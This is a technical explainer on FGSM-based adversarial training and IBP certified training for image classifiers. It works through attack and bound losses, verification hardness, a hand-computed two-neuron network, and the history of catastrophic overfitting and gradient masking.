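# FGSM adversarial training and certified training: why cheap robustness is hard to verify

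## Training against an attack and training against a bound

Adversarial training and certified training are two families of methods for making a neural network resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most of the research on both concerns image classifiers. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example and fits the network to the result. The version that takes the least computation uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one extra gradient computation. Certified training, in its plain form, computes a limit on the damage any attack could do and trains the network to lower that limit, without running an attack. Networks from adversarial training tend to withstand attacks, but nobody can prove them robust. Certified training provides proofs of robustness, but the resulting networks make more mistakes on ordinary images.

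A classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x, such as the list of pixel values in an image, and returns one score per class. Researchers call these scores logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. If the correct label is y, the logit margin against another class i is

m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x).

The classifier is right when every margin is positive, so the smallest one, m(x), decides. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which depends on the logits only through these margins:

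L(θ, x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i(x))), summed over all i ≠ y.

The loss falls whenever a margin grows. The networks here alternate between affine layers, which multiply by a weight matrix W and add a vector b, and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero.

An adversarial example is an input that a network puts in the wrong class, even though it differs from a correctly classified input by too little to matter to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known demonstration. Changing the values in a photograph by at most 0.007, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record on the scale used, changed the class that a leading image classifier of the time assigned to it. The radius ε is the most that any coordinate of the input x may change in either direction. Each coordinate may change independently of the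 others, so the allowed inputs fill a box centred on x, called an ℓ∞ ball. With pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers often use ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### One training problem and two substitutes for it

A network is robust at x if m(x′) is positive for every x′ in the box. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this requirement into a training objective with two nested parts:

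minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with every |δ_j| ≤ ε ].

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation of a given input that causes the highest loss, called the worst-case loss. The outer minimization looks for parameters that make the worst-case loss small. A small enough worst-case loss is a guarantee, since it covers every allowed perturbation. But nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. The loss of a ReLU network has many local maxima as a function of the input, and finding one gives no information about the values of the others.

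Both families of training therefore put something computable in its place. An attack returns one point x_adv inside the box, and adversarial training uses the loss at that point. A maximum over the box is at least as large as the value at any one point, so the attack loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. A bounding method returns, for each wrong class, a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the box. Certified training puts these numbers into the cross-entropy formula in place of the margins. Since the loss only rises as margins shrink, the result cannot be less than the worst-case loss. Together:

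attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) sets out both halves of this chain and the properties of the loss that the right-hand half relies on. It also constructs training losses that range from one end of the chain to the other, a technique later methods use to mix attack and bound.

Even if the margin limits were exact, the bound loss would often exceed the worst-case loss. The margin against "cat" may be smallest at one corner of the box and the margin against "dog" at another, but a real perturbation is a single point, so it may not reach both minimums.

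Training against an attack lowers an estimate that sits below the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss can stay high. The attack loss falls if the network becomes robust, but it also falls if the network changes so that the attack stops finding the damaging points. Single-step training sometimes fails in this second way, which is called catastrophic overfitting. Training against a bound lowers an estimate that the worst-case loss can't exceed. But a loose bound can stay high even when the network is perfectly robust, and training then gives up accuracy to reduce a risk that comes only from the looseness of the bound.

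### From losses to accuracies

The same reasoning carries over from losses to the percentages that papers report. Take the smallest margin and compare three values of it for one test image: the value at the point an attack found, the true minimum over the box, and the lower limit that a proof method can establish. They satisfy

proved margin ≤ worst-case margin ≤ attacked margin.

If the proved margin is positive, so is the worst-case margin, and if the worst-case margin is positive, so is the attacked one. Counting the images for which each is positive, and dividing by the size of the test set, gives

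verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. A stronger attack can only lower it, so careful evaluations use long multi-step attacks or AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Verified accuracy, which many papers call certified accuracy, is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's classification is correct under every perturbation in the box. A better verifier or more computing time can only raise it. Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly, is at least as high as true robust accuracy because the box includes the unperturbed image.

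The order is reversed for accuracy, since the attack gives the smallest loss but the largest accuracy. Both orderings hold only when the attack, the true worst case and the bound refer to the same network and the same ε, and published comparisons often break this condition. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, De Palma and colleagues cite an empirical robust accuracy of 57.70% at ε = 4/255 and a best verified result of 9.54% at ε = 1/255 on a shrunken version of the images. These figures show that provable robustness lagged far behind, but they come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy of either one.

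### The attack: one gradient step, or several

Before 2014 the known way to find adversarial examples was a constrained optimiser too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula:

x_FGSM = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

It comes from treating the loss as if it were linear near x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

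L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Each δ_j can take any value from −ε to ε independently of the others, so each term can be maximised separately. The largest value of g_jδ_j is ε|g_j|, reached at δ_j = ε when g_j is positive and at δ_j = −ε when it is negative. Setting every coordinate this way gives the FGSM perturbation and raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), the maximum possible within the box. FGSM therefore exactly maximises the linearised loss, which is an approximation of the true loss. The perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient entries, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, and the attacked image lands on a corner of the box unless some gradient entry is exactly zero.

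The sum over coordinates also explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. If a linear score has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at ε. For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, the loss is an increasing function of a linear score, so FGSM finds the true worst case despite using a linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits at ε = 0.25.

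A deep network is only locally close to linear, over a range that depends on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on a loss that weighted the clean image and its FGSM version equally, recomputing the attack as the parameters changed. A similar network without this training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST; with it, the error fell to 17.9%. Training on random shifts of ±ε per pixel left the error at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered as well as its size. But the test used the same attack as the training. By the chain above, 17.9% is only a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the experiment doesn't show how much higher that error is.

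The natural remedy is to repeat the step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the repeated version: take a short step along the sign of the gradient, clip any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value, recompute the gradient at the new point, and go again. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the box and call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD:

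x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ),

where η is the step size and Π is the clipping. Because PGD takes a fresh gradient at each point, it can follow a loss surface that bends, where FGSM commits to the slope at the start. Running it from several random starts guards against one unlucky climb.

*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compares training methods by counting gradient computations. PGD training with N steps is typically N times slower than standard training, while one pass through the data with FGSM training takes as much computation as two standard passes. With ten steps, the difference can determine whether a laboratory trains a large robust network at all, which is why interest in single-step methods continues.

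How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places in the box, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a peak. A small network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify it as a 2. One example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it proves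 that a network can survive a strong attack without being robust.

### The bound: passing a box through the network

Gowal and colleagues trained against the other side of the chain with interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest bounding method in use. IBP keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron. At the input these are x − ε and x + ε. For an affine layer it is convenient to switch to the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

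μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-width needs absolute weights because the worst case for one output has every input leaning whichever way its weight favours: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. This is the sign argument behind FGSM over again. FGSM applies it once, to the slope of the whole network at x; IBP applies it to each layer in turn.

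A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it acts on the two limits directly:

l″ = max(0, l′) and u″ = max(0, u′).

If l′ is positive, the neuron is on for every allowed perturbation, and if u′ is negative, it is off for every one. If l′ is negative and u′ is positive, the neuron may be unstable, meaning it is on for some perturbations and off for others.

At the last layer Gowal and colleagues bound the margins directly instead of the logits. Each margin is a difference of two logits, and therefore an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights w_i equal to the row of W for class y minus the row for class i. The guaranteed margin is

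m̲_i = w_i·μ + (b_y − b_i) − |w_i|·r,

and the IBP loss is the cross-entropy of these guaranteed margins, log(1 + Σ exp(−m̲_i)). Bounding the two logits separately and subtracting would give a weaker result, because it would let the same hidden neuron be high for one logit and low for the other. If every m̲_i is positive, the network is provably robust at x. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

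IBP's bounds become loose when layers are stacked. For a single affine layer, the bounds on each output are exact. For two affine layers with no ReLU between them, the true half-width is |W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r, which adds the magnitudes of positive and negative paths from an input to an output instead of letting them cancel. IBP tracks the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together, and the resulting error compounds with depth. On a network trained without regard to IBP, the bounds can be too wide to prove anything.

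Gowal and colleagues found that training can adjust a network's weights so that the crude IBP limits are close to tight. They raised ε slowly from 0 and gradually shifted from the ordinary loss to, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, an equal mix of ordinary and IBP loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the share of test images without a proof of robustness fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%.

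More elaborate bounding methods have in practice trained worse networks than interval bound propagation (IBP), even though they give tighter limits on any given network. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) attributes IBP's advantage to a loss that behaves better under gradient descent. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP, and that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean images than conventionally trained ones.

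### What a verifier can return

A verifier measures verified accuracy after training, and it need not use the bound from the training loss. In principle, it could determine exactly whether the network is robust on each image. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can meet a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. No known algorithm for such problems is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

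The argument encodes 3-SAT as a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU computes this expression. The outputs for n clauses can sum to n only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast way to decide what the network can output would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

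Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out two gaps in the proof: it never showed that a satisfying input could be written in a reasonable number of digits, and its encoding of true and false as real numbers did not quite work. They repaired both and showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, then addressed robustness directly, proving that finding an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius is NP-complete and that the complementary problem, proving that none exists, is coNP-complete. These are all worst-case results over all possible networks. A particular trained network may be far easier to verify, and certified training depends on that.

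The ReLUs make verification hard. Once each one is fixed as on or off, the network is an affine function, and linear programming finds its smallest margin quickly. Only unstable ReLUs, which can be either on or off within the allowed perturbations, add on/off patterns to consider, and each one can double the number.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) sorts the available tools by what they can establish. An attack can refute robustness by finding an adversarial example, but failing to find one proves nothing. An incomplete verifier, such as IBP used on its own, can prove robustness but not refute it. A positive lower bound on the margin proves that the network is robust on that image, while a negative one leaves the case undecided. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or refutes robustness in every case.

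The usual complete method is branch-and-bound. It first uses an incomplete verifier to compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If that bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the problem, typically by treating the "on" and "off" states of one unstable ReLU as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each. Fixing the neuron's state tightens the bounds. The algorithm discards any case whose lower bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest, while running attacks on them to find a real counterexample. It stops when no cases remain (proved), when an attack succeeds (refuted), or, in practice, when time runs out (undecided).

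Verification time depends heavily on ε, because a larger box makes more ReLUs unstable. Katz and colleagues tested a 300-ReLU network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. For one input, their verifier proved robustness at radius 0.01 in 6 seconds and at radius 0.1 in 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but Kaulen and colleagues still describe hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable budget.

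Images that the verifier cannot decide count against the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a cheaper relaxation when it timed out, and recorded the image as attackable if that failed too. This is the right convention for a guarantee, but it means that a low verified accuracy can reflect both images that have an adversarial example and images for which the verifier ran out of time.

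If a network trained with FGSM scores 40% under PGD and 5% under a verifier, its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between the two. PGD may be missing adversarial examples, as it did for the handwritten 8, in which case the network is hardly robust. Or PGD may be nearly right, and the verifier may be unable to prove robustness because of unstable ReLUs that training did nothing to discourage. Marro and Lombardi offer some support for trusting attacks, at least on small networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 models small enough to solve exactly, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2 to 5% on average. But a pool of seven attacks is stronger than PGD alone, and their networks were far smaller than the ones people want to use.

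## A two-neuron network worked by hand

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to produce this uncertainty, and it is small enough to work out exactly. The one below is an illustration made for this text, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic short. It has two classes, so there is a single margin:

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − v·ReLU(−x).

The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. We call ReLU(x) the right neuron because it is on when x is positive, and ReLU(−x) the left neuron because it is on when x is negative. For positive v, the graph of m is a tent that peaks at 1 when x = 0 and falls at rate 1 to the right and rate v to the left. The weight v is the only one not yet fixed, and most of what follows depends on its value.

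The clean input is 0.1, where the margin is 0.9 and the loss is 0.341. With radius ε = 0.7, x ranges over [−0.6, 0.8]. This range contains zero, so both ReLUs are unstable.

### Attack, true minimum and bound

FGSM uses the slope of the loss at 0.1. The margin decreases to the right of that point, so the loss increases, and FGSM moves x the full 0.7 to the right, from 0.1 to 0.8. The margin at 0.8 is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. The value of v makes no difference because the left neuron is off at both points. PGD started from the clean input also moves right and ends at 0.8, however many steps it takes.

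The margin is tent-shaped, so its true minimum, the worst case, is at one end of the range. The margin is 0.2 at the right end and 1 − 0.6v at the left end. The left end is lower when v exceeds 4/3, and its margin is negative when v exceeds 5/3.

IBP computes a range for each neuron separately. The right neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.8, and the left neuron's between 0 and 0.6. The margin subtracts both, so its guaranteed value is

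1 − 0.8 − 0.6v = 0.2 − 0.6v.

This bound combines the highest output of the right neuron, which requires x = 0.8, with the highest output of the left neuron, which requires x = −0.6, even though no single input produces both.

All the looseness comes from the unstable ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, the range would be [0, 0.2], the left neuron would output 0 throughout, and the IBP bound of 0.8 would be exact. Once ε passes 0.1, the left neuron can switch on, and IBP subtracts an extra v(ε − 0.1) even while the true minimum stays at the right end.

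The outcome depends on v as follows:

- If v < 1/3, the IBP bound is positive, and IBP alone proves that the network is robust at this input.
- If 1/3 ≤ v < 5/3, the network is robust, but IBP fails to prove it.
- If v > 5/3, the network misclassifies x = −0.6, but FGSM still lands on an input that the network classifies correctly.

| v | Margin at the FGSM point (loss) | True minimum margin (loss) | IBP lower bound (loss) | Outcome |
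|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 (0.598) | 0.2 (0.598) | 0.02 (0.683) | Robust, and IBP proves it |
| 1 | 0.2 (0.598) | 0.2 (0.598) | −0.4 (0.913) | Robust, but IBP leaves it undecided |
| 2 | 0.2 (0.598) | −0.2 (0.798) | −1.0 (1.313) | Not robust, but FGSM finds no failure |

A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.693, so any higher loss means a negative margin. The FGSM column is the same in all three rows.

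### Two causes of low verified accuracy

IBP fails to certify this input both when v = 1 and when v = 2. When v = 2, an adversarial example exists, so no verifier can prove the network robust. When v = 1, the network is robust, but the IBP bound is too loose to prove it. A verifier that runs out of time also fails because its bounds are still too loose. A vulnerable network can be fixed only by changing its weights, while a robust network with a loose bound may need only a better verifier.

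A very negative IBP bound does not necessarily mean that a network is vulnerable. Suppose we add two more neurons to the v = 1 network, both computing ReLU(x), with output weights +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the margin is unchanged. But IBP treats them as independent, which lowers its bound by another 0.8, to −1.2. The robust network now has a worse bound than the vulnerable one with v = 2.

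*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar small example. In its two-input network, the wrong class's logit is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the IBP bound allows it to be up to 0.6 above.

The v = 1 tent, 1 − |x|, illustrates a theorem about the limits of IBP. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. The tent classifies all three robustly at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours and therefore the limit for any classifier. Around 0, however, the IBP bound is 1 − 2ε, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.5. Rewriting the network can't fully fix this, because the paper proves that no ReLU network of any shape lets IBP prove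 all three points robust at every radius below 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between verified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem gives this explanation limited support, because it rules out only proofs that reach the decision boundary. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier proof that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are arbitrarily close to exact. So at any fixed radius below 1, some network classifies the three points robustly and IBP can prove it, though that network may be much larger. A second theorem from Mirman and colleagues applies at fixed radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. At radius 0.5, for example, IBP cannot prove any such network robust on nine points spaced 2 apart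 with alternating labels.

So the looseness depends on both the function and how the weights represent it. Training can therefore reduce the looseness by changing that representation.

### Finding the failure when v = 2

An attack on the v = 2 network fails only because it starts on the wrong side of the peak. Suppose it starts instead from a point drawn uniformly from [−0.6, 0.8]. If that point is below zero, the loss increases to the left, so a step of 0.7, clipped to the range, ends at −0.6, where the margin is −0.2. If the point is above zero, the step goes right and ends where the margin is at least 0.2. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

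More gradient steps don't improve these odds, because PGD moves away from zero on whichever side it starts. But the probability that every start misses the failure falls to 6% with five independent starts and 0.4% with ten.

Finding the failure from a random start is easier here because the network has only one input. If a failure required ten inputs all to start on their negative sides, with the same odds for each, a random start would succeed about once in 4,800 tries. The v = 2 tent is a small example of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause attacks to fail, so a network looks robust when it isn't. Trained networks can develop the same fault.

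### Settling v = 1 by splitting

When v = 1 no attack can succeed, and what is missing is a proof. Splitting on the sign of x supplies it:

- For x between 0 and 0.8, the left neuron is off and the margin is 1 − x, which is at least 0.2.
- For x between −0.6 and 0, the right neuron is off and the margin is 1 + x, which is at least 0.4.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust on the whole range. IBP computes both exactly when given the smaller ranges. For v = 2, the same split gives bounds of 0.2 on the right and −0.2 on the left, and evaluating the network at −0.6 confirms that it is not robust there.

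The split works only if the verifier uses what it implies about x. If the verifier records that the right neuron is on but leaves the range of x at [−0.6, 0.8], IBP still allows the left neuron to output as much as 0.6, and the bound stays at −0.4. To improve the bound, the verifier has to infer that x is at least 0 and shrink the range, or split the left neuron as well.

With one input, splitting the input range at zero has the same effect as splitting a ReLU, but with thousands of pixels the two methods are very different. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting inputs as inefficient in high dimensions and splitting ReLUs as far more efficient, which is why verifiers for image classifiers mainly split ReLUs.

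The trouble is how fast the cases multiply. Take k inputs, each ranging over [−0.8, 0.8], and the margin

0.8k + 0.1 − (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_k|),

where a pair of ReLUs computes each absolute value. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust. For every input whose sign is still open, IBP counts both neurons of the pair at their maximum and subtracts 0.8 too much. One open sign is enough to make the bound negative, so a verifier that combines IBP with splitting has to fix all k signs in every branch. That makes 2^k cases: 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty.

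In any network, each unstable ReLU doubles the worst-case search, so stabilising one in advance halves that search, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out. Even so, the survey *SoK* (2020) reports that some complete verifiers handle networks with several thousand neurons. It helps that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers usually study, according to Mao and colleagues.

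Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who added a training penalty to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs so that an exact solver would have fewer cases to check afterward.

### Settling v = 1 with a tighter bound

A verifier can also avoid the split by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. The triangle relaxation does this for an unstable ReLU. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output a must satisfy

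a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last condition is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together the three conditions enclose a triangle in the plane of inputs and outputs. For the right neuron, with l = −0.6 and u = 0.8, the triangle has area 0.24. IBP keeps only the input and output ranges, so it allows every point in a rectangle of area 1.12.

For the tent network the upper lines are

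ReLU(x) ≤ (4/7)(x + 0.6) and ReLU(−x) ≤ (3/7)(0.8 − x).

Substituting both lines into the margin for v = 1 gives m(x) ≥ (2.2 − x)/7. This bound decreases as x increases, so its minimum over the range is 0.2, at x = 0.8. That is the exact minimum margin, and the proof needs no split. IBP failed because it allowed x to be 0.8 for one neuron and −0.6 for the other, which can't happen here because both lines use the same x.

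The calculation works for every v ≥ 0 and gives the smaller of 0.2 and 1 − 0.6v. Baader and colleagues prove more generally that the triangle relaxation is exact for any convex, piecewise linear function of one input when a network with one hidden layer represents it in a standard form. The negative of the tent is such a function. The relaxation also settles the k-input example above without splitting, because each pair of neurons there depends on its own input.

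The triangle bounds are no longer exact when two inputs interact. Baader and colleagues use the example of the maximum of x and y, which one ReLU can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line for ReLU(x − y) is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computing this function gives exact triangle bounds on every box. Image classifiers combine thousands of inputs, so even this relaxation is likely to give somewhat loose bounds, and a verifier may still have to split.

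### What each loss does to v

The same computations explain why training against an attack and training against a bound produce different networks. Suppose training can change only v, starting from v = 2.

The FGSM loss is the loss at x = 0.8. The left neuron is off both there and at the clean input x = 0.1, so the derivative of either loss with respect to v is zero for every value of v. FGSM training therefore leaves v at 2, with an FGSM loss of 0.598, and the network still fails at x = −0.6.

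This holds in larger networks too. An attacked example provides a gradient only for weights that affect the output at the attacked point, and the outgoing weights of a neuron that is off there have no effect. In practice, other training images will turn the neuron on and provide some gradient for its weights, but that gradient reduces the loss at those images and need not protect this one.

The IBP loss depends on v through the bound 0.2 − 0.6v, and its derivative is

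0.6 / (1 + exp(0.2 − 0.6v)).

At v = 2 this derivative is 0.439, so gradient descent lowers v. With a step size of 0.1, v falls below 5/3 after eight steps, and the network becomes robust at this input. IBP can prove this robustness only after roughly 45 steps, when v falls below 1/3. Training continues to lower v until it reaches 0 after nearly 60 steps, where the IBP bound equals the true minimum of 0.2.

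Training on the exact worst-case loss, if it could be computed, would lower v only to 4/3, where the two ends of the range have equal margins. Below 4/3, the worst case is at x = 0.8, where v has no effect. FGSM training therefore fails to lower v when it is harmful, while IBP training keeps lowering v long after it has become harmless.

With a random start, the attacked point is −0.6 in 43% of steps. The left neuron is on there, so the attack loss depends on v. Averaged over all starts, the derivative with respect to v is about 0.14 at v = 2, a third of the IBP figure. That would be enough to repair this network eventually, but it depends on how often the starting point falls on the left, which can be very rare when a network has many inputs.

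### The price of the bound loss

Driving v to 0 does no harm as long as x = 0.1 is the only training input. If we add a second input at x = −1.5 from the opposite class, the network classifies it correctly when m is negative. At the same radius, its range is [−2.2, −0.8], which does not overlap the original input's range. With v = 1.3, the network is robust at both inputs because the margin is at least 0.2 over the original range and at most −0.04 over the new one.

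IBP can prove the original input robust only if v is below 1/3. At that value the margin at −1.5 is about 0.5, so the network misclassifies the new input without any perturbation. In this example no value of v gives both an IBP proof at 0.1 and a correct answer at −1.5, although a range of values makes the network truly robust at both. The bound loss penalises a weight that does no harm at 0.1 and is necessary for a correct answer at −1.5.

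Mao and colleagues worked out when this conflict disappears. For a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP bounds are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have weights of the same sign. In the tent network, the path through the right neuron has weight −1 and the path through the left neuron has weight v, so the signs agree only when v is 0 or negative. The margin then has no peak and never rises as x increases. In a larger two-layer network without ReLUs, with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the condition leaves only 19 of the 100 input–output signs free to choose.

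They also measured how close trained networks come to this ideal. Their measure, tightness, is the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP range. They computed it for boxes so small that no ReLU changes state, so it includes the error from cancelling paths through the layers but not the effect of unstable ReLUs. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, PGD training gave a tightness of 0.007 and a clean accuracy of 69.3%, while IBP training gave a tightness of 0.977 and a clean accuracy of 42.2%. At a tightness of 0.007, the IBP ranges are over a hundred times wider than the exact ones, so an IBP verifier can prove very little about the PGD-trained network, even if it is robust.

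IBP training gives up some clean accuracy without gaining verified accuracy in return. Mao and colleagues compared it with SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked point instead of to the whole allowed region. At ε = 2/255, SABR's tightness was only 0.182, against 0.803 for IBP, but it had higher verified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%) and higher clean accuracy (75.6% against 63.0%). At ε = 8/255, SABR's tightness rose to 0.950, and its verified accuracy was almost the same as IBP's (31.2% against 31.0%).

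## FGSM training on CIFAR-10: the 2020 collapse and its repair

Before 2020 most researchers regarded FGSM training as a failure, largely because of ImageNet experiments in 2016 and 2017. Their distrust was justified, since networks trained this way resisted FGSM but broke under attacks that take several steps. Wong and colleagues then reported that one change, a random starting point, let single-step training produce CIFAR-10 classifiers that withstood long PGD attacks. They also found that small departures from their recipe could reduce accuracy under PGD to zero within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data).

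### Why researchers distrusted FGSM training

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch of 32 with attacked versions. Their main attack was a close relative of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the correct class, it takes one step that lowers the loss for y_LL, the class the network considers least likely:

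x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)).

At a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, training raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same step several times, the trained network classified only 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

A network trained with FGSM classified 88.7% of FGSM-attacked images correctly at radius 8, but only 76.6% of clean ones, so the attack made the images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the perturbation, and the perturbation is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to read the label from it. They found that the effect vanished with attacks that did not need the true label and with multi-step attacks. They advised against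 measuring robustness with FGSM in its usual form.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation because the same effect appeared in its experiments even when the attack had no access to the true label. The paper reports a slightly negative correlation between the loss gradients at clean and attacked images for some small perturbations. A step along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss instead of raising it, which would make the attacked image easier to classify even if it carried no trace of the label.

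Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective. A flexible enough network can reach a global minimum of the FGSM objective either by becoming robust or by weakening the attack, and the training loss alone doesn't show which has happened. They called the second kind of minimum degenerate and found signs of it in the network from the 2016 study. The single-step attack produced on average 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A flat loss surface could not explain the weaker attack, since the adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

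Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks. Perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3 made a separate network, Inception v4, misclassify 39.2% of images, while those from the adversarially trained version made it misclassify 31.1%. If training had only taught the network to resist strong perturbations, those perturbations should have remained as effective against Inception v4. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction to rule out label leaking, and the single-step attack still weakened in most of the networks they trained.

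### Gradient masking and its symptoms

The tent network with v = 2 was a small example of gradient masking, because its slope at the clean input pointed away from the failure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, stress that masking can make an attack fail without shrinking the set of inputs that fool the network.

Designers sometimes cause masking, for example by adding a preprocessing step that has no useful derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking of this kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also examined PGD training and found no such masking. Masking can also arise by accident, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak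 Attacks* (2018) points out. This happens in FGSM training, where the network learns masking because it lowers the training loss.

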